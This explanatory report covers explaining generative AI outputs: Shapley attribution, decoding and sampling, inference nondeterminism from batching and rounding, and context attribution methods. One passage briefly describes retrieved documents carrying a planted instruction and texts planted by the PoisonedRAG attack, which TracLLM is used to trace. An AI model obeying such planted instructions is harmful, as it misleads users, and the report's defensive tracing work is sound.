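# Why generative AI models are harder to explain than classifiers: sampling, multimodality and hallucination

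## From explaining a classifier to explaining a generator

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make a model's behaviour intelligible to people. Researchers developed most of its standard methods for classifiers, which take an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and return a score, such as the probability that the applicant will repay or that the photograph shows a dog. Generative models, which write text or produce images, came into wide use after 2022. Their outputs are long and often differ each time for the same input, and a fluent sentence from such a model may be false. Researchers have mostly applied the classifier methods to these models, with mixed results.

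### What the methods do on a classifier

Call the model f and the loan application x. Suppose that f(x), the estimated probability of repayment, is 0.20 for one applicant, while the average over all applicants is 0.50. A *feature attribution* divides the gap between these two numbers among the parts of the input, such as income and existing debts. For a photograph, the parts are regions of the image, and the attribution is usually shown as a heat map. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, the score would have passed the bank's threshold if the applicant's income had been 6,000 euros higher. Both methods need a *target*, which is the thing being explained. For the loan application, the target is a single number, and it stays the same however often the bank submits the same application.

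The best-known attribution rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition among its members. An input part's *Shapley value* is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other parts. Write N for the set of all n input parts, and v(S) for the model's expected score when only the parts in the subset S are known. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

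The term in brackets is what part i adds to the subset S. The fraction weights that amount by the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. For example, an application might have two parts, income and debt. The score is 0.50 with neither known, 0.40 with income alone, 0.45 with debt alone, and 0.20 with both. Income lowers the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.25 if it comes after debt, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.175. The same calculation for debt gives −0.125.

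These two values add up to −0.30, the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.20. The *efficiency* axiom guarantees this by requiring the values to sum to v(N) − v(∅). The *symmetry* axiom gives the same value to two parts that add the same amount to every subset of the others, and the *null-player* axiom gives zero to a part that never changes the score. Only one rule satisfies these three axioms and a fourth, which requires the values for a sum of two games to equal the sum of their values. That uniqueness is much of the rule's appeal. The exact values are hard to compute because twenty input parts already have more than a million subsets, so SHAP, the popular family of tools built on the formula, often has to estimate them from a sample.

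### Classifier explanations are not clean either

The phrase "when only the parts in S are known" leaves the analyst a choice. Most models cannot run with the income field blank, so the analyst fills it with an average, with draws from other applicants, or with values that are plausible given the rest of the form, and each choice can produce different attributions. Other methods use a different approach. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to f's behaviour near x. Two reputable methods can therefore rank the same inputs in different orders. *Explainability in Generative AI* (Kumarage and Saarela, 2025), a review of earlier reviews, counts this "disagreement problem" among the faults that generative models inherit. The benefit to users is also modest. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) cites a 2023 comparison in which only 20% separated the best method, counterfactuals,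 from the worst, which simply showed people the model's probability.

A preprint of May 2026 has a harsher result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning correlated with one another. Their definitions are narrow:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution to the first is larger.
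- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair and leaves no ties.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose one training run yields a model that relies on income and another yields a model that relies on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of these features first, say income. Stability requires the same ranking for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to the second.

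The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order, so its practical importance depends on how often that assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. Over twenty retrainings, SHAP can rank each first about half the time, so the reason a US lender gives a rejected applicant would depend on a random seed.

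The size of the imbalance between two interchangeable features depends on the type of model. In a random forest, where many decision trees train independently, it shrinks as the number of trees grows. In gradient boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, the preprint's formula gives the favoured feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times the weight of the other, where ρ is their correlation. The measured imbalance was much smaller. At ρ = 0.9 the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but trees with a single split gave 1.99. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more retrained models, which they report brings reversals below 1%, though it means reporting ties.

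All of this instability comes from outside the deployed model, either from a new training run or from a different choice of method. If the classifier and the method stay fixed and the Shapley values are calculated exactly, a second run gives the same numbers as the first. With a generator, the second run may give different numbers because the output itself may have changed.

### A generator is a distribution

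A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For a prompt x and an answer y that consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the answer is the product of the next-token probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A generative model defines a probability distribution over every possible output for a given input, and a user sees one sample from it.

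This report uses the question "When is Orla Fenwick's birthday?" as a running example. Fenwick is an invented local historian with little presence online. If the model gives the token "March" a probability of 0.20, and then gives "12" a probability of 0.10 after "March", the answer "March 12" has a probability of 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. A user may well get "March 12" now and "June 3" a minute later, and the next section explains why.

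Schneider explains that every word the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one. So "March" is among the causes of "12", although the user never typed it. The loan classifier has nothing comparable. But the difference between the two models is partly one of degree. Each separate step is an ordinary classification, with the whole vocabulary as the set of labels, and the old methods apply there much as before. *Who is Responsible?*, a survey of responsible generative AI by Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), formally describes the generator as a distribution that depends on the input, on context such as retrieved documents, and on the settings that control the random draw. It treats the predictive model as the special case in which nothing is random.

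Diffusion image generators produce their distribution differently. During training, developers gradually add random noise to real images until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by an encoded version of the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

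### Choosing what to explain

The Shapley formula needs a number v(S) for every subset S of the input. The loan classifier supplied that number, but a generator produces a distribution over texts, so someone has to decide which number to take from it before attribution can begin. Orla Fenwick's case has at least four candidates.

| Target | The question | The quantity |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Why "12" after "March"? | Probability 0.10 |
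| One answer | Why "March 12"? | Probability 0.02 |
| A property of the answer | Why any date at all, when the model could have admitted ignorance? | Total probability of all answers that give a date, say 0.90 |
| The distribution | Why this particular spread of dates and refusals? | No single number |

The choice of target can reverse the explanation. Suppose an analyst replaces "Orla Fenwick" with another obscure name, and the probability of "March 12" falls from 0.02 to 0.003, while the probability of getting some date falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. The name was decisive for the answer "March 12" but hardly affected whether the model gave a date. Both findings are correct. Someone who wants to know where "March 12" came from needs the first, and a developer who wants the model to stop guessing needs the second. An attribution is close to useless here unless its target is specified, whereas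 in the loan example the target was obvious.

Counterfactual explanations run into a related problem. A rejected loan application stays rejected until some change to it raises the score enough, so that change helps explain the rejection. When a generative model is asked for someone's birthday, the date can vary between runs of the same prompt. An analyst who edits the prompt, runs it once and gets a new date has therefore learned very little about the effect of the edit. The explanation has to describe how the edit changes the probability of an answer, which the analyst must either read directly from the model or estimate from many runs.

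*Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a systematic review from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, goes too far when it argues that justifying one output cannot be the definition of the task, and that an explanation should account for how probability distributions, internal variables and sampling together produce families of plausible outputs. Someone who has just received a wrong birthday has one output in hand, and the probability of that output is a definite number that changes with the wording of the prompt. One can explain why "March 12" had a 2% chance. The random number generator then determined which date was drawn, so no property of the prompt can explain why it was March 12 rather than another date.

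The same review counts internal representations and training data among the "targets" of an explanation. It seems clearer to treat them as places to look for a cause. The target is still "March 12" whether its cause lies in the prompt, the model's activations or some half-relevant web page.

### Three obstacles, and what researchers have done about them

Raza and colleagues name three obstacles to explanation beyond those of conventional machine learning. First, stochastic generation, for instance through temperature and top-k settings, produces different outputs from identical prompts, which makes explanations hard to reproduce. Second, multimodal models combine text, images and audio, so an explanation has to cover how the model relates and merges them. Third, models hallucinate and their outputs are brittle to changes in prompt wording, so explaining them requires methods that can diagnose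 gaps in provenance and failures of reasoning.

Asking a model for Orla Fenwick's birthday can involve sampling, multimodality and hallucination. The model's answer differs from one run to the next. If the user attaches a photograph of her gravestone, the model may draw the date from the question, the carved numerals or both. The date may also match nothing in the photograph or the training data.

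Some of these obstacles already existed for classifiers. Classifiers that take both text and images predate chatbots, and explaining them already meant dividing credit between the two. Classifiers also make confident mistakes, but a misclassified photograph is a wrong choice from a short list that the developers wrote, while a hallucinated birthday is a specific claim from outside any such list, so it is natural to ask where it came from. Randomness changes the most, because it affects both what is being explained and what a repeated explanation should agree with. Raza and colleagues therefore want an explanation to stay stable under small changes to the input and under changes to the random seed, although only the first test is meaningful for a deterministic classifier.

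Most explanation methods in use were not built for generators. *Explainable Generative AI* covers 18 earlier reviews and 45 empirical studies. Among the empirical studies, modified versions of older techniques are the most common, followed by unmodified ones, and new techniques are rare. The review also cites thirteen studies whose explanation techniques remain unevaluated, and it notes that many of the reported metrics measure the model's performance rather than the quality of the explanation. Kumarage and Saarela had already found the same dependence on older techniques in nine reviews, and they trace the poor fit to those techniques' assumption that each input has one fixed output.

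Both reviews come from the same faculty and use the same search terms, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The search required some form of both "explainable AI" and "generative AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, and it excluded preprints. Much research on the inner workings of language models is called interpretability and appears first as a preprint, so new methods are probably more common than the count suggests.

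The label "generative" can also mislead when a generative model is used as a classifier. One study in *Explainable Generative AI* applies LIME and SHAP to a version of the language model Mistral-7B adapted to detect cyber-harassment. Detection is a classification task, so the usable word scores these older tools give there are not evidence that they would give usable scores for an open-ended answer.

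People who must contest a decision or answer for it have the strongest need for a repeatable explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a right to explanation of individual decisions, and it covers cases where a human decides on the basis of AI output, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86*. The guide gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but it predates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date probably still stands, though this is an inference from its position in the Act, not an official confirmation.

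## Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Most software picks each token by a random draw, so a user who asks twice for Orla Fenwick's birthday may get "March 12" and then "June 3". The model itself computes the scores used in the draw, and these hardly change between runs. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on variable behaviour in AI agents, therefore call it imprecise to describe a language model as inherently random, since the same model can often run with the draw switched off. On a shared server, however, switching off the draw does not make the output repeatable.

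### One decoding step

At each step the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A separate program, the *decoder*, then has to choose one. It first divides each logit z by a number T, the *temperature*, and applies the *softmax* function, which turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one:

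$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The decoder may then discard unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps few tokens when the probability is concentrated in a few and many when it is spread out. In both cases, the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

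Last, the decoder draws a token. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then takes a number u from a random number generator and outputs the token whose segment contains u.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities in the first row below.

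| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| T = 1, top-k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |

If u is 0.70, the decoder outputs B at temperature 1, because A's range ends at 0.665. At temperature 0.5, the same u gives A. At temperature 1, a top-p value of 0.9 keeps only A and B, whose combined probability is 0.910, so it has the same effect as top-k sampling with k = 2. With top-p at 0.8 and temperature at 0.5, only A is left, so the decoder outputs A for any u.

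### How small differences compound

At temperature 1, two runs choose the same one of these three tokens with probability 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 0.51. The probability that they match on all ten of ten independent choices like this is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.001. At temperature 0.5, the two probabilities rise to 0.77 and 0.07, so even a fairly cautious setting rarely gives the same ten tokens twice.

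Real text has fewer open choices than this. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Reproducibility* that in many predictions one token has a probability close to one, for example when it completes a word already begun. Two answers about Orla Fenwick may therefore share a stock opening and not differ until the month.

After that, the runs draw from different probabilities. The probability of 0.10 for "12" applied only after "March", and a run that has drawn "June" has a different context from then on. In a software agent, the difference can affect actions as well as text. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent in which a few different tokens lead it to escalate to a human instead of looking up an order. The agent then receives a different result and continues from there.

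Sampling is still repeatable in principle. Computers normally use a *pseudo-random* generator, a deterministic algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same *seed*. Hydari and Iqbal explain that two copies of a model with the same prompt, decoder and seed will give the same answer if they compute the same logits. Both copies draw the same first token, so they have the same context for the second token, and so on to the end of the answer. In practice, the copies often compute different logits even when the prompt, decoder and seed match.

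### Why temperature zero does not settle it

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the softmax formula, so software usually treats that setting as *greedy decoding*, which takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one at random. The output can still vary from run to run. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrated this and traced most of the remaining variation to the way servers group requests.

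The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the order of the additions can change the result. A language model computes many sums of thousands of terms for every token.

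Rounding alone does not explain why the order of addition would differ between two runs of the same prompt. For the ordinary running of language models, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the usual explanation that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. A typical pass through a language model includes no operation whose order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives results identical to the last bit.

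The order of addition depends on the *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. With a large batch, the *kernel* (the low-level routine that carries out an operation on the GPU) can give each core whole sums to compute. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a single sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which the user can't see or control. If the two highest logits are almost equal, the change in rounding can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other token.

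Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 greedy completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 completions account for at most 8 of the distinct texts, so at least 72 came from later splits among the other 992.

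### The price of identical outputs

The remedy is to use *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This is difficult for attention, the operation through which the model draws on earlier tokens. If the text so far has 1,000 tokens, a standard kernel might split them into four pieces of 250, one per core, but use a different number of pieces under a different load. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead. It always divides the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the partial sums are always the same. With such kernels, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

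Deterministic outputs take longer to compute. In a test on Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 sequences of 90 to 110 tokens from a single GPU running vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The default configuration took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42.

Later papers have misreported these results. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, attributes the 1,000-completion experiment to Qwen3-8B, the wrong model, and says throughput fell by 61.5%. The run time rose by 61.5%, from 26 to 42 seconds, which means throughput fell by about 38%.

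Other developers have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a post about the serving program SGLang, reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with two of the program's three attention kernels, with individual results from 24% to 55% depending on the kernel and the length of the text. The average is not strictly comparable with the 61.5%, because the two groups used different software and workloads. In 50 trials of one test, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced a single output in every test. LMSYS still calls the deterministic mode significantly slower and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

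### How much the rounding matters

A more direct approach is to round less. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 7 bits of precision. FP16 is also 16-bit but keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding in all three formats. They repeated every test in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

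The differences were largest for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging outputs on more than 90% of the problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, or nearly three problems, and zero in FP32. The length of its BF16 answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at such length, the BF16 figures were 1.71 points and 211 tokens.

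In one of the paper's examples, a small shift in probabilities was enough to make two BF16 runs diverge. At the point where they diverged, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the scheduling of parallel threads, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage as an example of the incomplete explanation. The measurements don't depend on this explanation. The twelve configurations differed in hardware and batch size, and either difference can change the order of addition without unpredictable scheduling.

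FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged.

Rounding also affects ordinary sampling. Fu and colleagues ran prompts 50 times on a single GPU in BF16, batched with other questions, and compared token probabilities instead of finished texts. Across four models and four types of processor, the probabilities varied noticeably when they lay between about 0.1 and 0.9 and very little when they were close to 0 or 1. The logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities, so the pattern comes from softmax. A small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by roughly p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.025 and a probability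 of 0.99 by only 0.001. "March", at 0.20, would move to about 0.216. The same noise affects any explanation score that an analyst calculates from that probability.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, counted how often batching changes the top-ranked token. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on identical text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the results at 32,640 steps. The top token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32. Nothing changed when they ran the text alone a second time as a control, which agrees with Thinking Machines Lab's account. In a separate FP16 run, every change occurred at a step where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart, and only 4.3% of steps were that close.

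A change rate of around 1% can affect many answers because a single change is enough to alter the rest of an answer. When a fine-tuned version of the model answered 256 school mathematics questions, 53.8% of its greedy answers differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 197 changes in about 30,000 steps, or 0.66% per step, and the average answer was 119 tokens long. If changes occurred independently, about 54% of answers would have at least one (1 − 0.9934¹¹⁹), almost exactly the share they found. They then trained the model to separate its two highest logits, which cut the share of diverging answers to 38.1%, but its accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%.

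The studies disagree about whether larger batches increase variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation as batches grew, Yuan and colleagues found more in small batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no trend between batches of 2 and 64. There may be no general rule, because software libraries select a method of addition for each combination of sizes. With texts of 384 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw disturbances at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 and 16 and at none in batches of 32. With 512 tokens, they saw none at any of the three batch sizes. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

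### Models behind a commercial interface

Someone who uses a model through a company's servers cannot choose the kernels or the number format. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 hosted models on 60 graduate economics problems, each in four versions, and ran every version five times at temperature zero. A consistency index, which equals 1 when all five final answers match, averaged between 0.86 and 0.88 depending on the version. That is about 0.65 changes of answer in every five runs, not counting differences in wording. Rounding is only one possible cause. Akimitsu reached the models through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to the companies that run them, so successive requests may have gone to different providers, and some models may not have applied the temperature setting.

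At least one frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, according to OpenRouter. OpenRouter says requests that include these settings go through, but the values have no effect. This applies to requests sent through OpenRouter's gateway, which could remove the settings before passing a request on. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's own interface ignores the settings or rejects the request. Either way, users cannot request greedy decoding, so anyone who wants to explain the model's answers has to work with samples.

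The user's prompt may also be only part of what the model receives. A hosted assistant can add search results, stored memories or hidden instructions, and its provider can replace the model with a newer version. Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed does not control any of these. Anyone who wants to repeat a run exactly needs a record of the full context as well as the settings.

### What determinism buys

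A developer who controls the whole system can reproduce outputs exactly and still use random sampling. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed with each request, and the same input and seed give the same output at any temperature. Hydari and Iqbal recommend reproducible runs for finding out whether a change in behaviour came from the prompt, the tools or a new version of the model, because they rule out random sampling as the cause.

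An output that repeats on every run is still one draw from the distribution. In the Feynman experiment, batch-invariant kernels reduced 80 texts to one, but the near-ties in probability that had separated the texts remained. The kernels resolved each near-tie the same way every time. For evaluating models, Yuan and colleagues prefer taking several random samples and reporting the average with error bars, when resources allow, to using a single greedy run.

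Greedy decoding can produce especially misleading output. Suppose that "March" is the most likely first token of the answer about Orla Fenwick, with a probability of 0.20, and that "12" is the most likely day after it. Greedy decoding then returns "March 12" every time, although the model gives that answer a probability of only 0.02. The complete answer "I don't know" might have a probability of 0.08, but greedy decoding would never produce it because its first token is less likely than "March". A user who asked ten times and got the same date each time could easily mistake the repetition for confidence.

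## Explaining one recorded output

Suppose a user asks a model for Orla Fenwick's birthday and saves the answer, "March 12". Asking again may produce another date, but an analyst can still study the saved answer in two ways. The simpler method keeps the text fixed and compares its probability under different prompts. The other keeps the random noise from the original run fixed and works out what the output would have been with a different prompt or a modified model. With either method, differences between results don't come from a new random draw.

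### Scoring a fixed text

*Fixed-output scoring* measures how much the log-probability of a recorded output y falls when the analyst removes part i from the prompt x. Write x₋ᵢ for the prompt without that part. The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score splits in the same way:

$$s_i=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_{-i})}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x_{-i},\,y_{<t})}.$$

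Here y₍<t₎ means the recorded tokens before position t. The analyst gives the model these tokens and reads off the probability of the next one, so no sampling is involved. Only rounding can make two runs of this calculation differ.

Suppose the user had pasted a parish newsletter that mentions Fenwick's birthday into the prompt.

| Token | Probability with the newsletter | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
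| "March" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| "12" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.02 | 3.47 |

The newsletter made the date 32 times as likely, and most of its score comes from the day, not the month.

A few tokens can dominate the sum, and they may not be the ones the analyst wants to explain. Suppose the answer was "Certainly! March 12", and the prompt also contained an instruction to be cheerful. If "Certainly" has a probability of 0.50 with that instruction and 0.01 without it, that word alone adds 3.91 to the instruction's score. The instruction then outranks the newsletter, although it had no effect on the date. An analyst interested in the date should score only the date tokens.

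That advice fails when a model reasons at length before it answers. If the recorded reasoning contains "the newsletter gives March 12", the final "March 12" stays likely even without the newsletter, because the model can copy the date from its reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticizes summing over all the tokens because summing treats all intermediate tokens as contributing equally, and it builds a graph of attributions instead.

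### Why "March" and not "June"

*Contrastive attribution* explains why the model favoured one token over a named alternative. Yin and Neubig introduced it for language models in 2022. The target is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In that ratio the softmax denominators cancel, so at temperature 1 the target is just the difference between two logits:

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=z_a-z_b.$$

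Suppose that removing the word "birthday" from the original question cuts the probability of "March" from 0.20 to 0.02 and the probability of "June" from 0.16 to 0.016. The ordinary score of "birthday" for "March" is the natural log of 10, or 2.30. Its contrastive score against "June" is zero, because both probabilities fell by the same factor. The word explains why the model produced a month, but not why it favoured March over June.

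The result depends on the alternative. The word "birthday" could again have a large score if the alternative is "I", the first token of "I don't know". An analyst therefore has to say which alternative the user had in mind.

### When documents overlap or depend on each other

Many assistants now answer from dozens of retrieved documents, and removing these one at a time to see which affected the answer can miss the important ones. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a television release date. One document states the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output the same date. Removing either document has little effect on the answer because the other still supplies the date.

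In the opposite case, the answer needs both documents. Suppose one says Fenwick was born on the day the mill burned down, and the other dates the fire to March 12. The table compares this case with one where each document gives the birthday outright. In both cases, "March 12" has a probability of 0.64 with both documents and 0.02 with neither.

| Score of each document | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
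|---|---|---|
| Probability with that document alone | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Fall in probability after removing it | 0 | 0.62 |
| Shapley value | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Each of the two simple scores fails in one column. The Shapley value gives the documents credit in both columns, but it is the same number in each, so a reader cannot use it to tell whether the documents were interchangeable or jointly necessary.

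*ContextCite* (2024) reduces the cost by removing random groups of sources and fitting a simple model to the results. The follow-up *AttriBoT* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. Split the context into sources, such as sentences, and choose at random which to keep.
2. Run the model once on the shortened context and record the probability p of the original answer as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Repeat this for many random selections.
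4. Fit a Lasso regression, a linear model with a penalty that sets many of its weights to exactly zero. Each source's weight is its score.

The method needs few runs only if few sources matter. *ContextCite* tested this with Llama-3-8B's answers on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets, one of news summaries and one of questions. It counted a source as relevant to a sentence if removing the source changed the sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. Removing sources at random also helps with duplicates, since some selections leave out both copies. But a linear model gives each source a single weight, so it has the same limitation as the Shapley value.

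### Longer contexts and fewer runs

Most of the later work tries to reduce the number of runs. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), Pan, Murugesan and colleagues use the results so far to decide which combination of segments to test next. They report up to 30% fewer model queries with equal or better attributions. *AttriBoT* measures the effect of each removal on a smaller model, though its attributions become less faithful to the original model as the substitute shrinks. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are enough to approximate every single-removal score at once, with a mathematical guarantee that depends on a stability assumption.

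TracLLM searches by elimination. To find the five most influential of 200 documents, it can divide them into ten groups of 20, score each group, and discard the five lowest. It then splits the remaining groups in half and repeats the process until each of the five groups holds one document. This takes much less computation than testing 200 documents separately, but it can't recover a document from a discarded group.

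Wang and colleagues also change the Shapley calculation by averaging only a document's largest contributions, for example the top 20%. A document often contributes almost nothing until its partner is present, so averaging over all subsets dilutes its score. The change makes important documents easier to find, but the scores no longer have to add up to the total change in probability. In one test, TracLLM found 89% of the malicious texts that an attack called PoisonedRAG had planted among the documents for a question-answering dataset. TracLLM is still slow, and *AttnTrace* (2025) reports that it takes hundreds of seconds for a single response.

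*TokenShapley* (2025) links each token of the response to individual tokens of the context, so an analyst could in principle trace "12" to one numeral in the newsletter rather than to a whole paragraph.

Researchers usually evaluate these scores by removing sources again. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common tests. In one, researchers remove the highest-ranked sources and measure how far the log-probability of the answer falls. In the other, called LDS, they check whether the scores predict the relative effects of removing different sets of sources. Both tests measure how well the scores reflect the model's behaviour when sources are removed, which can differ from what a reader means by a source. If a model learned Richard Feynman's birthplace in training, removing a biography from the prompt may barely change its answer. The biography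 then gets a low score even though it states the birthplace correctly.

### Removing a word without leaving a gap

Deleting a word from a prompt can leave an unnatural sentence, such as "When is Orla Fenwick's?" If the answer's probability then falls, the broken grammar may be partly responsible, along with the missing word. Removing a whole document is less likely to cause this problem.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the gap by averaging over every token that could fill it. Their score for the token at position μ is

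$$A_\mu=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{v}p(y\mid x_{\mu\to v})\;p(v\mid x_{-\mu})},$$

where x with the subscript μ → v is the prompt with token v in that position. The last factor is the probability of v given the rest of the prompt, including the words that come after it. A language model does not output this directly, because it predicts each token only from the earlier ones. Shilpika and colleagues obtain it with Bayes' rule. For each candidate v, they multiply its probability given the earlier words by the probability of the later words once v is in place, and then divide by the sum of these products over the whole vocabulary.

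Suppose only "birthday", "funeral" and "wedding" fit the question, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If "March 12" has a probability of 0.02 after "birthday" and 0.004 after each of the others, the weighted average is 0.012. The score of "birthday" is log(0.02/0.012), or 0.51. If the rest of the prompt had made "birthday" 98% certain, the score would have been only 0.02, although swapping the word would have had the same effect. A token can therefore score near zero because it was easy to guess, even if changing it would affect the output.

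A negative score means that the answer would have been more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position. Shilpika and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a text labelled "Passage", followed by a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched, and the model's answer was muddled. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the calculation favoured "entence" in its place. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer, and so did the nonsense word "Passentence".

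The evaluation is small, covering seven prompts and eight models, none with more than about 1.7 billion parameters. On the six models where Shilpika and colleagues could compare their score with five existing methods, it was usually better or close. Computing the score takes a lot of computation because every position in the prompt requires a calculation over the full vocabulary. They suggest using only the most likely replacements to save time.

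### What a fixed-output score leaves out

A fixed-output score explains why the recorded text was possible or likely, but not why the decoder drew that text instead of another. The method also needs token probabilities. Shilpika and colleagues note that these are easy to obtain when a model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a company's interface. Many hosted models do not provide them. Pan and colleagues describe their method as suitable for models behind such interfaces, but it also uses log-probabilities. The analyst has to score a text that already exists, so an interface that reports probabilities only for newly generated tokens is not enough. Without suitable access, the analyst can instead estimate probabilities from repeated runs, which the next section covers.

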